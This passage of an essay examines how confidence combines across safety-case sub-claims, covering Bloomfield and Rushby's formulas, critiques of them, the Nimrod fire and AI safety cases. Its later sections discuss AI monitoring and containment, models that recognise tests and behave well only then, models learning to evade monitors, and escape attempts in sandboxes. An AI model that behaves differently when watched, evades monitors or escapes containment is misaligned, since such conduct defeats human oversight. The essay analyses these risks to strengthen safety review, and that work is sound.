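| 99.9% | 90% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 99.005% | 99.99% |

We can guarantee 99% confidence in the whole only if the doubts about the sub-claims add up to no more than 1%. If 100 sub-claims share that doubt equally, each needs 99.99% confidence. Proving that they are independent would hardly relax this requirement, because when the total doubt is small, multiplying the confidences gives nearly the same answer as adding the doubts. Developers can therefore add the doubts.

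### Low confidence in large arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby used these two calculations in their 2022 report and expected any good estimate to lie between the two results. This is wrong for sub-claims that tend to be true together. In one of their examples, a system has to keep its tasks separate in both time and memory, and the same operating system kernel may enforce both kinds of separation. If each claim is 95% likely, and only a kernel fault could make either false, then it is also 95% likely that both are true, although multiplying gives only 90%.

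They had a partial answer to this. Someone assessing one sub-claim in a sound case can assume the others are true, so their figure may already be a conditional probability. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right result even when the sub-claims depend on one another. But this works only if the assessors made that assumption.

Both calculations give low figures for large arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby considered an argument in which every step has three sub-claims and a side-claim. If confidence in each item at the bottom is 99%, multiplying gives 96% after one level, 85% after two and less than 8% after four. Adding doubts gives zero confidence after four levels. An argument with four levels rests on 256 items, and the results depend only on the confidence in those items, not on the quality of the reasoning above them.

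A developer could therefore seem to lose confidence by arguing more carefully. For the more critical levels of aircraft software, DO-178C requires developers to connect the code to the high-level requirements through low-level requirements. This takes more evidence, which lowers the calculated confidence unless the smaller steps are more certain. Bloomfield and Rushby think the smaller steps can be much more certain, and they let assessors adjust the result to reflect this.

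How high the figure has to be depends on its use. Bloomfield and Rushby give this formula for the probability that a system survives n uses without a critical failure, where p is the probability that a faulty system fails on any one use:

P(no failure in n uses) = P(no faults) + P(faults) × (1 − p)^n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If an assurance case gives 90% confidence that there are no critical faults, the system has at least a 90% chance of never failing critically. One approved aircraft type in ten could still have such faults, so regulators also need evidence from flight tests and early service. The methods for combining that evidence with the assurance case need at least 90% confidence to begin with. Multiplying the confidence in ten independent items at 99% each gives just over 90%, and an eleventh item brings the result below 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expected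 people to make the final judgement on the case as a whole instead of taking it from a calculation.

### Choosing a formula by how the sub-claims relate

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either calculation for general use, because both were too conservative and almost entirely ignored the argument's structure. In their new method, reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound. They then choose a formula for each step based on how its sub-claims relate, and multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim.

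Sub-claims are diverse when they give different reasons for believing the same thing. Suppose engineers use testing and static analysis to show that software has no unreachable code. Testing leaves 5% doubt and static analysis leaves 10%. If the two methods miss problems independently, both miss the same problem only 0.5% of the time (5% × 10%), so Bloomfield and Rushby put the confidence at 99.5%.

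They then suppose that reviewers are only 90% confident in the side-claim that the methods are diverse and independent enough. This lowers confidence in the conclusion to about 89.6%, and they conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But testing alone gave 95%, and adding static analysis shouldn't make engineers less confident if the only worry is that the two methods might share a weakness. Multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim treats the conclusion as false whenever the side-claim is false, which is too pessimistic here.

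Sub-claims are partitioned when each covers a separate set of circumstances. In another example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone and 10% from everything else, including both together. Confidence in the three sub-claims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The method takes a weighted average:

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905

Sub-claims are cumulative when each depends on the earlier ones and all are necessary. For example, a safety team might have to detect an AI-assisted cyber attack, revise the safety case and then take the AI system offline. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the conditional probabilities for such sub-claims.

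They illustrate the formulas with three sub-claims that have probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the cumulative case, they assume that the second has a probability of 0.89 if the first is true, and that the third has a probability of 0.95 if the first two are true.

| How the sub-claims relate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption (sum of doubts) | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
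| All needed and independent (product) | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| All needed, each building on the last (cumulative) | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Separate circumstances, equal weights (partitioned) | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Separate circumstances, unequal weights (partitioned) | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.86 |
| One covers everything the others do (containment) | The largest of the three | 0.9 |
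| Independent reasons for one claim (diverse) | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

(They print 0.865 for the unequal weights, but their own expression comes to 0.86.)

For more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which claims depend on which, with conditional probabilities attached. They return to Rushby's example in which an incorrect system passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the test oracle is poor. If engineers first require a specification that they judge highly testable, the oracle is more likely to be right, and the chance that an incorrect system passes falls to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that these probabilities are invented, but they value the exercise because it makes people think about how the sub-claims depend on one another.

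### More confidence than the weakest sub-claim allows

Suppose the three sub-claims are that a valve, a pump and a controller work, and the larger claim is that all three work. The larger claim entails each sub-claim, so its probability can't exceed 0.8. Only the first three results in the table are within this limit, so the others can't be the probability that all three parts work.

The diverse result, 0.997, is the probability that at least one of three independent claims is true. It would be the right figure for three pumps if any one of them could do the whole job. The partitioned result is the probability that the system copes with whichever circumstances arise, if each set of circumstances is weighted by its probability. In the hazard example this is 90.5%. A developer would be wrong to report that figure as confidence that "every hazard is under control", because the probability that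 the system can cope with all three sets of circumstances is between 65% and 80%.

If 100 sub-claims each have a probability of 99%, their average is 99% and the diverse formula leaves a doubt of only 1 in 10^200, but the probability that all of them are true may be zero.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their treatment of conjunctions is far from the usual one. Logical soundness requires every sub-claim to be true. When they assess confidence, however, they add together all the concerns that at least one sub-claim removes, where a concern is a possible situation in which the larger claim is false.

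Confidence in a claim can be higher than confidence in the argument for it when the claim could be true without the sub-claims. For example, software may have no unreachable code even if the tests missed their coverage target. An argument that relied on meeting the target would then be unsound, but its conclusion would still be true. This can't happen when a sub-claim is part of the larger claim. If the pump is one of three parts, "all three parts work" can't be more probable than "the pump works". Before choosing a formula, a reviewer should therefore ask whether each sub-claim is part of the larger claim or only a reason for believing it.

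Some methods make analysts answer a similar question. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes one by Hobbs and Lloyd, in which the analyst states at each step whether the sub-claims support the larger claim together ("A and B") or separately ("A or B"). The analyst also estimates how likely the larger claim is to be false even if all the sub-claims are true, or true even if they are all false.

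The diverse formula also mishandles prior probability. Bloomfield and Rushby measure confidence in a claim by its posterior probability given the evidence. Suppose that before checking anything, engineers are 90% confident that there is no unreachable code. Testing raises this to 95%, but static analysis is worthless and would leave them at 90% on its own. Together, the two methods should leave them at 95%. Multiplying doubts of 5% and 10% instead gives a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence, because it counts their initial confidence twice.

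With a prior of 50%, the same two posteriors would represent real evidence from both methods. If the methods' results are independent once we know whether the claim is true, the combined probability is 99.4%, close to what the formula gives. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask reviewers to check the weight of evidence before calculating, which should expose a worthless analysis. But a weak analysis might pass that check, and its contribution in the formula would still be too large.

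### Twelve methods and their own examples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examines twelve of the many methods for calculating confidence that were proposed before this one. Five used Bayesian belief networks, six used theories that represent uncertainty separately from belief, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed the example to see whether the result remained plausible. They kept the original weights and formulas where they could, which made it harder to object that they had misused the method.

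They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the last had an example that they couldn't usefully vary.

Some methods let good evidence hide bad evidence. Graydon and Holloway extended one example to 21 hazards, and one such method gave a score of 0.801 to the claim that developers had dealt with all of them. When they changed the evidence about one hazard from good to very bad, the score fell only to 0.765, and the argument remained acceptable. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. The score fell to 0.079, and the argument became unacceptable.

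In another example, the argument depended on a complete list of hazards. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% gave 90.0%, and lowering it to 0.1% still gave 86.4%. Someone who completely distrusts the list has no reason to be that confident in a system that the developers have checked only against it.

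A third method used a questionnaire about who had compiled the hazard log and who had verified it. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers who worked independently and had attended the required training but had a long record of incompetence. The method could still give very high confidence in their log, because its questions covered whether there was information about their competence, not whether they were competent.

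Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the methods worked in practice. They found an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that one method would make assessments more accurate. They considered this far too little to justify using the methods to decide whether to deploy a critical system. They did not claim that the underlying theories of probability were wrong. They suggested testing whether different analysts get similar results and whether low confidence predicts accidents.

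### Does the new method escape?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples do not apply to their method, mainly because reviewers check logical soundness before calculating anything. If one of twenty sub-claims has very little support, reviewers should reject it, and the argument then fails whatever its average score. They concede that their formulas, like most others, are not very sensitive to one weak sub-claim among many.

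This defends well against a sub-claim that nobody should believe, but less well against one that is barely good enough to accept. Nineteen sub-claims at 99% and one at 80% average about 98%, although the probability that all twenty are true is at most 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby hope the calculation will draw attention to such weak spots, but it can do so only if reviewers look at the separate figures. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the product and the sum of doubts as supplementary checks, since both change noticeably when one sub-claim is weak.

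For the list of hazards, their rule of multiplying by confidence in the side-claim does much better. If confidence in the other sub-claims is 90%, confidence in safety is 76.5% when the list is 85% likely to be complete, 89.9% when it is 99.9% likely, and 0.09% when it is 0.1% likely. (Their reply gives the lowest likelihood as 0.01%, but Graydon and Holloway used 0.1%.) The 0.09% is still best read as meaning that the argument gives almost no support, because a system can be safe even if its list of hazards is incomplete.

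Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about dividing claims. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%, but if we divide the stronger one into ten, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and say that confidence would fall if someone divided one test campaign into ten smaller ones. That may be true of dividing the evidence, but when we divide a claim, each part must be at least as probable as the whole, because the whole entails it. For example, "the system handles hazards 1 to 10" entails "the system handles hazard 1".

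Weighting by risk is a better answer. If the original two sub-claims each have half the weight, the ten new ones should share one of those halves, and the average stays at 72.5%. But somebody still has to choose the weights. Graydon and Holloway noticed that every published example they studied with hazard weights used equal ones, although hazards rarely matter equally.

The reply also provides no experiment or historical study, which is what Graydon and Holloway most wanted. Research on new methods continues. In the worked example in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), lowering confidence in an assumption lowers confidence in the top claim and makes that figure less certain. A sensible method should behave this way, but a worked example can't show that the method's figures are accurate.

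In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) mark each claim as true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a number. They use "true" or "false" only when the knowledge behind the claim is strong or they can safely treat the claim as an assumption. If a side-claim is false or uncertain, the claim it supports becomes uncertain, which seems right for a system whose list of hazards can't be trusted.

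They try this on software that looks for cracks in photographs. In tests, it finds about as many cracks as experts looking at the same images. But experts might find more when they inspect the structure in person. The top claim, that the software is as good as an expert's inspection, therefore remains uncertain, and an average could have hidden that.

Hafver and colleagues' method does not solve the problem of many small doubts adding up. If each of 100 sub-claims has strong enough support to count as true, then under the method their conjunction also counts as true, even if each sub-claim has a 1% chance of being false. Hafver and colleagues had not yet tested the method on real cases.

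## How should a reviewer check a safety argument built from many sub-claims?

A formula for combining sub-claims can't reveal which of them lack evidence, so a reviewer has to find that out before calculating anything. For each claim that rests directly on evidence, the reviewer can:

1. Split the claim into conjuncts by listing the cases it covers and the ways it could be false.
2. Write down what the developers measured, on which version of the system and in what conditions.
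3. Name the theory that leads from this measurement to the useful claim.
4. Match each conjunct to the evidence for it, and mark any conjunct that has none.
5. Ask what else would explain the evidence.
6. Test the side-claim that the list of parts is complete.

Bloomfield and Rushby give similar advice on choosing evidence, but they start with the evidence and consider the conjuncts later. It seems safer to split the claim first, because someone who already knows what evidence is available will tend to divide the claim into parts that the evidence covers.

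A theory, in this sense, is an established account of a method, such as a way of testing software. It explains how engineers carry out the method, why it works and which claims it can support. Specialists assess the theory separately, and many arguments can then refer to it. A reviewer doesn't have to repeat their assessment, but must check that the theory suits the system and that the developers applied it correctly.

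### From test coverage to "no unreachable code"

Suppose developers claim that a flight controller's software contains no unreachable code, such as a debugging routine that engineers have disabled for normal operation. Unreachable code is hazardous because a fault could cause it to run, with unpredictable results.

Unreachable code could be in the code the engineers wrote, in any libraries the program uses, or in any code the compiler adds when it translates the engineers' code into machine instructions. The claim therefore has at least three conjuncts.

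The developers' evidence is a set of tests they derived from the software's requirements. A tool recorded which parts of the code ran during the tests, and the developers report that they achieved the required coverage. For critical aircraft software, they may have to meet a demanding coverage criterion called MC/DC. When a decision in the software depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can affect the outcome by itself.

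The theory is roughly that if tests based on the requirements exercise all the code, then all the code can run when the software does its job. For this to work, Bloomfield and Rushby add the side-claim that the developers measured coverage on the executable object code (the instructions the processor runs). If the developers measured it on the source code (what the engineers wrote), Bloomfield and Rushby put confidence in the side-claim at zero. The measured claim still holds because the coverage figure is accurate for the source code, so a reviewer who checked only the figure's accuracy would miss the problem.

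| Conjunct | Does coverage of the source code support it? | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers' code has no unreachable parts | Yes, if they tested the version they will install | Records of which version they tested |
| The compiler added no unreachable parts | No | Coverage of the object code |
| The libraries have no unreachable parts | Only if the tool included them | A list of the files that the tool counted |

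Tests could also reach full coverage without showing that every line serves a requirement. The engineers may have tested a version with debugging switched on, so the tests ran the debugging routine even though it can't run in service. Or they may have noticed that some lines never ran and written extra tests just to reach them.

In an illustration by Bloomfield and Rushby, confidence is 80% in the measured claim, 90% in the side-claim and 95% in the inference from coverage to reachable code. Multiplying these gives 68.4% confidence in the useful claim. The separate figures help a reviewer more than the product does, because each doubt needs a different remedy. Developers can recheck the test records, measure coverage on the object code, or add another kind of analysis.

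If a conjunct has no evidence, the developers can add a sub-claim to the existing step, or leave the existing argument as it is and put a new step above it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that in the second case the existing argument supports only a weaker version of the original claim. Here the weaker version would be "the engineers' code has no unreachable parts", and the new step would combine it with evidence about the compiler and the libraries. One advantage of the second option is that the wording of each claim shows what the tests established.

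### What the bombers' bullet holes could show

The US Army Air Force claimed, in effect, that armour on the fuselage would save the most bombers. This could be false if enemy fire seldom hit the fuselage, if hits there seldom brought a plane down, or if armour did not stop the fire.

The bullet holes on returning planes support the conjunct that enemy fire hits the fuselage, but not the conjunct that such hits bring planes down. If anything, they count against the second, since every plane in the data had survived its damage. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the mistake to a change of subject, from damage in the measured claim to survival in the useful claim. They suggest restating the measured claim as "the fuselage is the part of the plane that can survive heaviest damage".

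They think it is a short step from there to the conclusion that planes with heavy engine damage did not return. But this step also needs a side-claim, that enemy fire hit the engines and the fuselage equally often for their size. If it did, an engine hit was only about 64% as likely as a fuselage hit to turn up on a returning plane (1.11/1.73). But if enemy fire hit the engines 36% less often for their size, we would see the same figures even if engine hits were no more dangerous than fuselage hits. Wald's recommendation to armour the engines was sensible, because there is no obvious reason why enemy fire would hit them less often, but a reviewer should still want that assumption written down.

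The list of parts is also worth checking. Besides the engines, the fuselage and the fuel system, it included the rest of the plane, which had the highest figure, 1.8 holes per square foot. So the claim that "the fuselage is the most heavily damaged part" is true only among the three named parts.

### Evidence that points the other way

A reviewer who asks what else would explain the evidence sometimes finds that it counts against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat an example by I. J. Good. Suppose we live in one of two worlds, each with a million birds that are not ravens. One world also has 100 ravens, all black. The other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. We pick a bird at random, and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so it counts against the claim that all ravens are black.

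A black raven can be evidence against "all ravens are black", even though it fits the claim. We are about ten times as likely to pick a black raven in the world with 1,000 of them, where the claim is false. If we thought the two worlds equally likely beforehand, picking one lowers the probability that all ravens are black from 50% to about 9%.

A record of faults that a system has survived could mislead reviewers in the same way. Suppose a controller has recovered from 1,000 faults in a year. Having so many faults may mean that the controller is badly built and therefore more likely to have a fault it can't survive, even though each recovery looks like evidence that it can recover from any fault. The reviewer should ask how many faults a well-built controller would have had in that year.

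### Testing the list of parts

When an argument divides a claim by hazard, the side-claim has to cover combinations of hazards as well as individual ones. Bloomfield and Rushby's two-hazard example therefore has a third sub-claim for everything else, including both hazards together. They add that such an argument might need another sub-claim for a hazard that recurs while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence.

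The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten hazards form 45 pairs, and nobody is likely to write a sub-claim for each. Developers can cover the remaining cases with one sub-claim about "everything else", but that sub-claim still needs evidence and is probably the hardest to support.

A reviewer can do a good test by comparing the argument with a list that someone else drew up for another purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an autonomous drone whose developers argue directly that it is safe and also that it complies with a published standard. If an objective in the standard has no counterpart in the safety argument, the developers attach it to the argument as a defeater. They can't count the claim above it as true until they have dealt with every such defeater. Some defeaters may turn out not to matter, but the developers have to explain why.

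### An aircraft with open hazards

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, most likely because leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. The official Nimrod Review (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE Systems had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", and had given its customer the impression that the work was complete.

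The claim that every hazard is under control has a conjunct for each hazard, so good evidence about the closed hazards can't establish it while others are open, however many the developers have closed. An open hazard may be safe, but nobody has shown that yet, and a reader who sees only a summary may not know this.

According to the review, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They made the same mistake as the engineers who were 95% sure of their untested pump. A long record of safe flights is evidence of how often the aircraft crashes, but only weak evidence that fuel can't leak onto a particular pipe. Reviewers who want to rely on the record should ask how often the conditions for that accident arose in those 30 years.

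Safety arguments other than the Nimrod's also have unsupported parts. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) lists common errors, based partly on a survey of real safety arguments. They include leaving out key evidence and inferring that a whole has a property because each of its parts does. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using knowledge of such fallacies to search for defeaters, although they expect their own method's strict rules to exclude most of these fallacies. Those rules can force developers to state that their evidence is enough, but a reviewer still has to notice what is missing from it.

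Practitioners seem to have little faith in quantitative methods for checking a safety argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion, and one had a positive view. Some doubted that a single figure could capture the qualitative information underlying an argument. These 19 interviews suggest that most reviewers will continue to rely on reading the argument, but they can't show that quantitative methods are unreliable.

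### Detecting every novel attack within a day

Barrett and colleagues applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method to an "inability" argument, which tries to show that an AI system is not capable of causing some harm. The claim at the top is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One of the two sub-claims below it is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Developers can't test a system for attacks that nobody has thought of, so this part of the argument relies on monitoring the world after deployment. Three of its sub-claims set time limits:

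- **Detection:** incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day.
- **Revision:** the developers update the safety case within five days of detecting a novel attack.
- **Removal:** they take the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The limits add up to seven days, the longest the larger claim allows. Barrett and colleagues invented the details for illustration and don't present the argument as strong, which makes it a useful exercise for a reviewer.

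The detection sub-claim is a conjunction of two claims. Monitoring has to detect every novel attack eventually, and it has to do so within a day. Barrett and colleagues separate the two when they discuss residual doubt, assuming for the sake of argument that the doubt is about timeliness and that the monitoring would find the attack given enough time.

The two conjuncts need different evidence. Suppose the developers have a log of 50 novel attacks, all of which their monitoring detected within a day. The log supports the claim that the monitoring is timely for the attacks it detects. But undetected attacks are not in the log, just as the planes that crashed were not in the Air Force's data. To support the claim about detection, the developers could stage attacks without telling the monitoring team and count how many it finds. Even this test would cover only the attacks that the developers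 could think of.

Barrett and colleagues recognise a deeper version of this difficulty. The argument relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee novel attacks. If someone doubts that the monitoring works, the method requires an assessment of the risk from attacks that the monitoring misses or detects late, but nobody can foresee those attacks either. They suggest relying more on resilience and arguing that it will be sufficient. That would at least replace a claim about unknown attacks with one about known defences, though that claim would need its own sub-claims and evidence.

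The removal sub-claim divides similarly. Its evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, with a side-claim that the test represents real conditions. Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater, which is evidence that the company won't follow the protocol under pressure. The test may show that the company can take the system offline within a day, but not that it will when doing so is expensive.

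The argument also includes a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay. This matters because the limits of one, five and one day leave no time to spare. If each of the two handovers took half a day, the total could reach eight days even though all three sub-claims were still true.

### A billion dollars in seven days

Another branch of the argument is meant to show that seven days would be fast enough. The measured claim is that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after detection, while the useful claim is that a novel attack using AI would not cause more than $1 billion of harm in seven days.

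A reviewer who compares the wording will find several gaps. The measured claim is about past attacks, while the useful claim is about attacks using AI, which might spread faster. The measured claim also covers only the time after detection, whereas the seven-day limit includes the time needed to detect the attack. An attack that did most of its damage before anyone noticed would still fit the measured claim. This part of the argument also considers only financial harm, as Barrett and colleagues note.

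Records of past losses may also be incomplete because victims don't disclose every attack. This is one of eight defeaters whose probability Barrett and colleagues estimated by asking 50 copies of a language model and giving the copies a summary of the answers, in up to five rounds. The estimate was 69% for undisclosed attacks and 67% for developers having incentives not to shut systems down, a defeater that bears on the removal sub-claim.

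Barrett and colleagues value the consistency of these estimates, which changed little when they repeated the process. But copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. The defeaters are more useful here as a guide to which conjuncts need attention.

### Zero or 22%

To show how confidence moves up through the argument, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence gave the detection, revision and removal sub-claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Allowing for doubts about the side-claims reduced these to 48%, 81% and 56%. Bloomfield and Rushby later described the reduced figures as estimates, but those figures rest on numbers that Barrett and colleagues chose for illustration.

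The doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts guarantees no confidence at all. Multiplying the three figures gives about 22%:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218

Bloomfield and Rushby returned to the example in 2025 and concluded that the product is exact here rather than approximate. Each activity depends on the one before it, and the wording of the sub-claims already allows for this. The revision sub-claim, for example, is about what happens within five days of detecting an attack, so its 81% is conditional on detection.

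The multiplication is exact, but it doesn't make the assumed inputs more accurate, and it leaves out the side-claim about delays. If reviewers were 90% confident that there would be no delays, the result would fall to 19.6%.

The 22% is also the probability that all three activities meet their own limits, which is more than the seven-day claim requires. If detection took two days and revision took three, the developers could still take the system offline on the sixth day, so the probability of meeting the overall limit could be higher. An exercise that timed the whole process would be more direct evidence for the overall limit, and the time each activity took would show where to improve the process.

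The 48% for detection hides a similar choice. Monitoring could have an 80% chance of detecting all the attacks and, if it does, a 60% chance of doing so within a day, or the two figures could be the other way round. Making timeliness certain would raise the result for all three sub-claims to 36% in the first case but only 27% in the second. Someone who sees only the 48% can't tell whether to pay for faster alerts or better detection.

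Barrett and colleagues also worked out what it would take to reach 95% for this small part of the argument. If the seven figures, three for the evidence and four for the side-claims, are all equal, each has to be about 99.3%, whether one multiplies them or adds the doubts. They doubt that developers could reach this for claims about future events. They note that several different arguments for the same claim might help, but that would not help with a conjunct that all of those arguments assumed.

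### Four claims about debate

Research on safety cases for AI continues to produce arguments in which several claims have to hold together. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the argument concerns a training method in which AI systems play a debating game. A developer has to defend four key claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a certain small fraction of cases.
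3. During deployment, while training continues, the error rate will not drift above a set limit.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes if its error rate stays within that limit.

A low error rate in tests at the end of training would be some evidence about the system's mistakes at that time, but it would not show that the rate will stay low or that a low rate is harmless. A system that made one mistake in 10,000 cases could still be dangerous if it could choose which case to get wrong. Evidence for the claim about outcomes has to address what a single mistake could do in actual use.

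The claims about drift and outcomes also have to use the same limit. One team might show that the error rate will stay below 1%, and another that the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes if the rate is below 0.1%. Each team would have supported its sub-claim, but the two results together would not rule out unacceptable outcomes, because the rate could still be above 0.1%. The sketch avoids this by using one symbol for the limit in both claims. In a long argument written by several teams, a reviewer would have to check that both claims use the same number.

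The argument also assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough across the relevant questions. This assumption needs its own evidence, because if the debate judges can be misled, the system could reach an equilibrium of the game and still give wrong answers.

### Three layers in a training run

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines have sections on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. The technical safeguards are alignment training, meant to make a model act as its developers intend; containment, meant to keep it inside its test environment; and monitoring, meant to detect misaligned actions.

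The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguing that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". A case for continuing a training run concerns a different context from a case for release, so evidence for one may leave parts of the other unsupported.

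A reviewer also has to ask whether the larger claim depends on all three safeguards working, or only on their not all failing at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) favours the second reading. It describes layers of protection in which, if one fails, others help to prevent harm, limit the consequences or alert people. A weakness in one layer doesn't refute such an argument, because it doesn't need every layer to work, but it does need the further claim that the layers won't all fail together.

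Suppose each of three layers has a 90% chance of working, and any one would be enough. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 99.9%. If only one cause can defeat them, and it defeats all three, the chance is only 90%. A model's ability to recognise tests might be such a cause, because the model could behave well whenever it recognised one and so make several layers look reliable. The guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

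The layers can also affect one another. Monitoring relies partly on a model's written reasoning, which may reveal an intention to cheat. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants to keep this reasoning hidden from the automated graders used in training, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. A careless attempt to improve alignment training could therefore weaken monitoring, and separate teams could each report progress on their own layer without noticing.

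The claim that monitoring will prevent harm is itself a conjunction. The monitor has to detect a misaligned action, the alert has to reach someone, and that person or an automatic system has to pause the run before harm occurs. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. The automatic pause supports the sub-claim that someone or something will respond, but whether the response is fast enough depends on how quickly the model could do harm, much as the seven-day limit depended on how quickly an attack could cause losses.

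Reviewers should take the same care with the evidence for detection. According to Bu, the guidelines call for high recall on known types of misaligned behaviour. Recall is the proportion of real cases that the monitor catches. High recall on known types supports the claim that the monitor catches those types, but the larger claim also covers types that nobody has seen. Developers also can't calculate recall from a list of the incidents they caught, because the missed ones aren't on it. They need cases that they planted or found in some other way.

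OpenAI's evidence for containment comes closer to matching each conjunct. The company has its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries and communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from. A model could succeed at any one of these and fail at the others, so it makes sense to test all three. But the results apply to the models that made the attempts. If training produces a more capable model, a reviewer has to ask whether the earlier failures to escape are still good evidence.

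OpenAI also says that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and system-level controls once a model has wider access. At each stage, it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient. It is right to assess the protections together, but the assessment should show which ones the argument depends on. When employees start using a model for practical work, a claim that once rested on the sandbox may have to rest on alignment, and the developers then need better evidence of alignment than they needed during training.

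### Who looks for the gaps

Barrett and colleagues recommend countering developers' confirmation bias by assigning other people to find flaws, first inside the organisation and then outside it. They describe an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

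Their checklist for these critics includes two errors that are easy to miss in a long argument. One is using a word in different senses, as when "uplift" means something stricter in the top claim than in the claims below it. The other is circularity, as when developers argue that a system lacks some ability by citing a test they designed on the assumption that it lacks that ability. Either error can leave every sub-claim with apparent support, so a reviewer who only matches claims to evidence might not find it.

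OpenAI's guidelines include some of the same ideas. As Bu describes them, someone other than the safety case's author looks for gaps and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause all affected training.

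The individual veto suits an argument whose parts are all necessary, because a majority can't outvote a reviewer who finds an unsupported sub-claim. It works only if someone finds the gap and is willing to stop the run. Bu lists as reviewers the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, who all work for the company. OpenAI would also give internal oversight bodies and auditors enough access to check the case. Barrett and colleagues go further and recommend that people from outside the developer search for defeaters.
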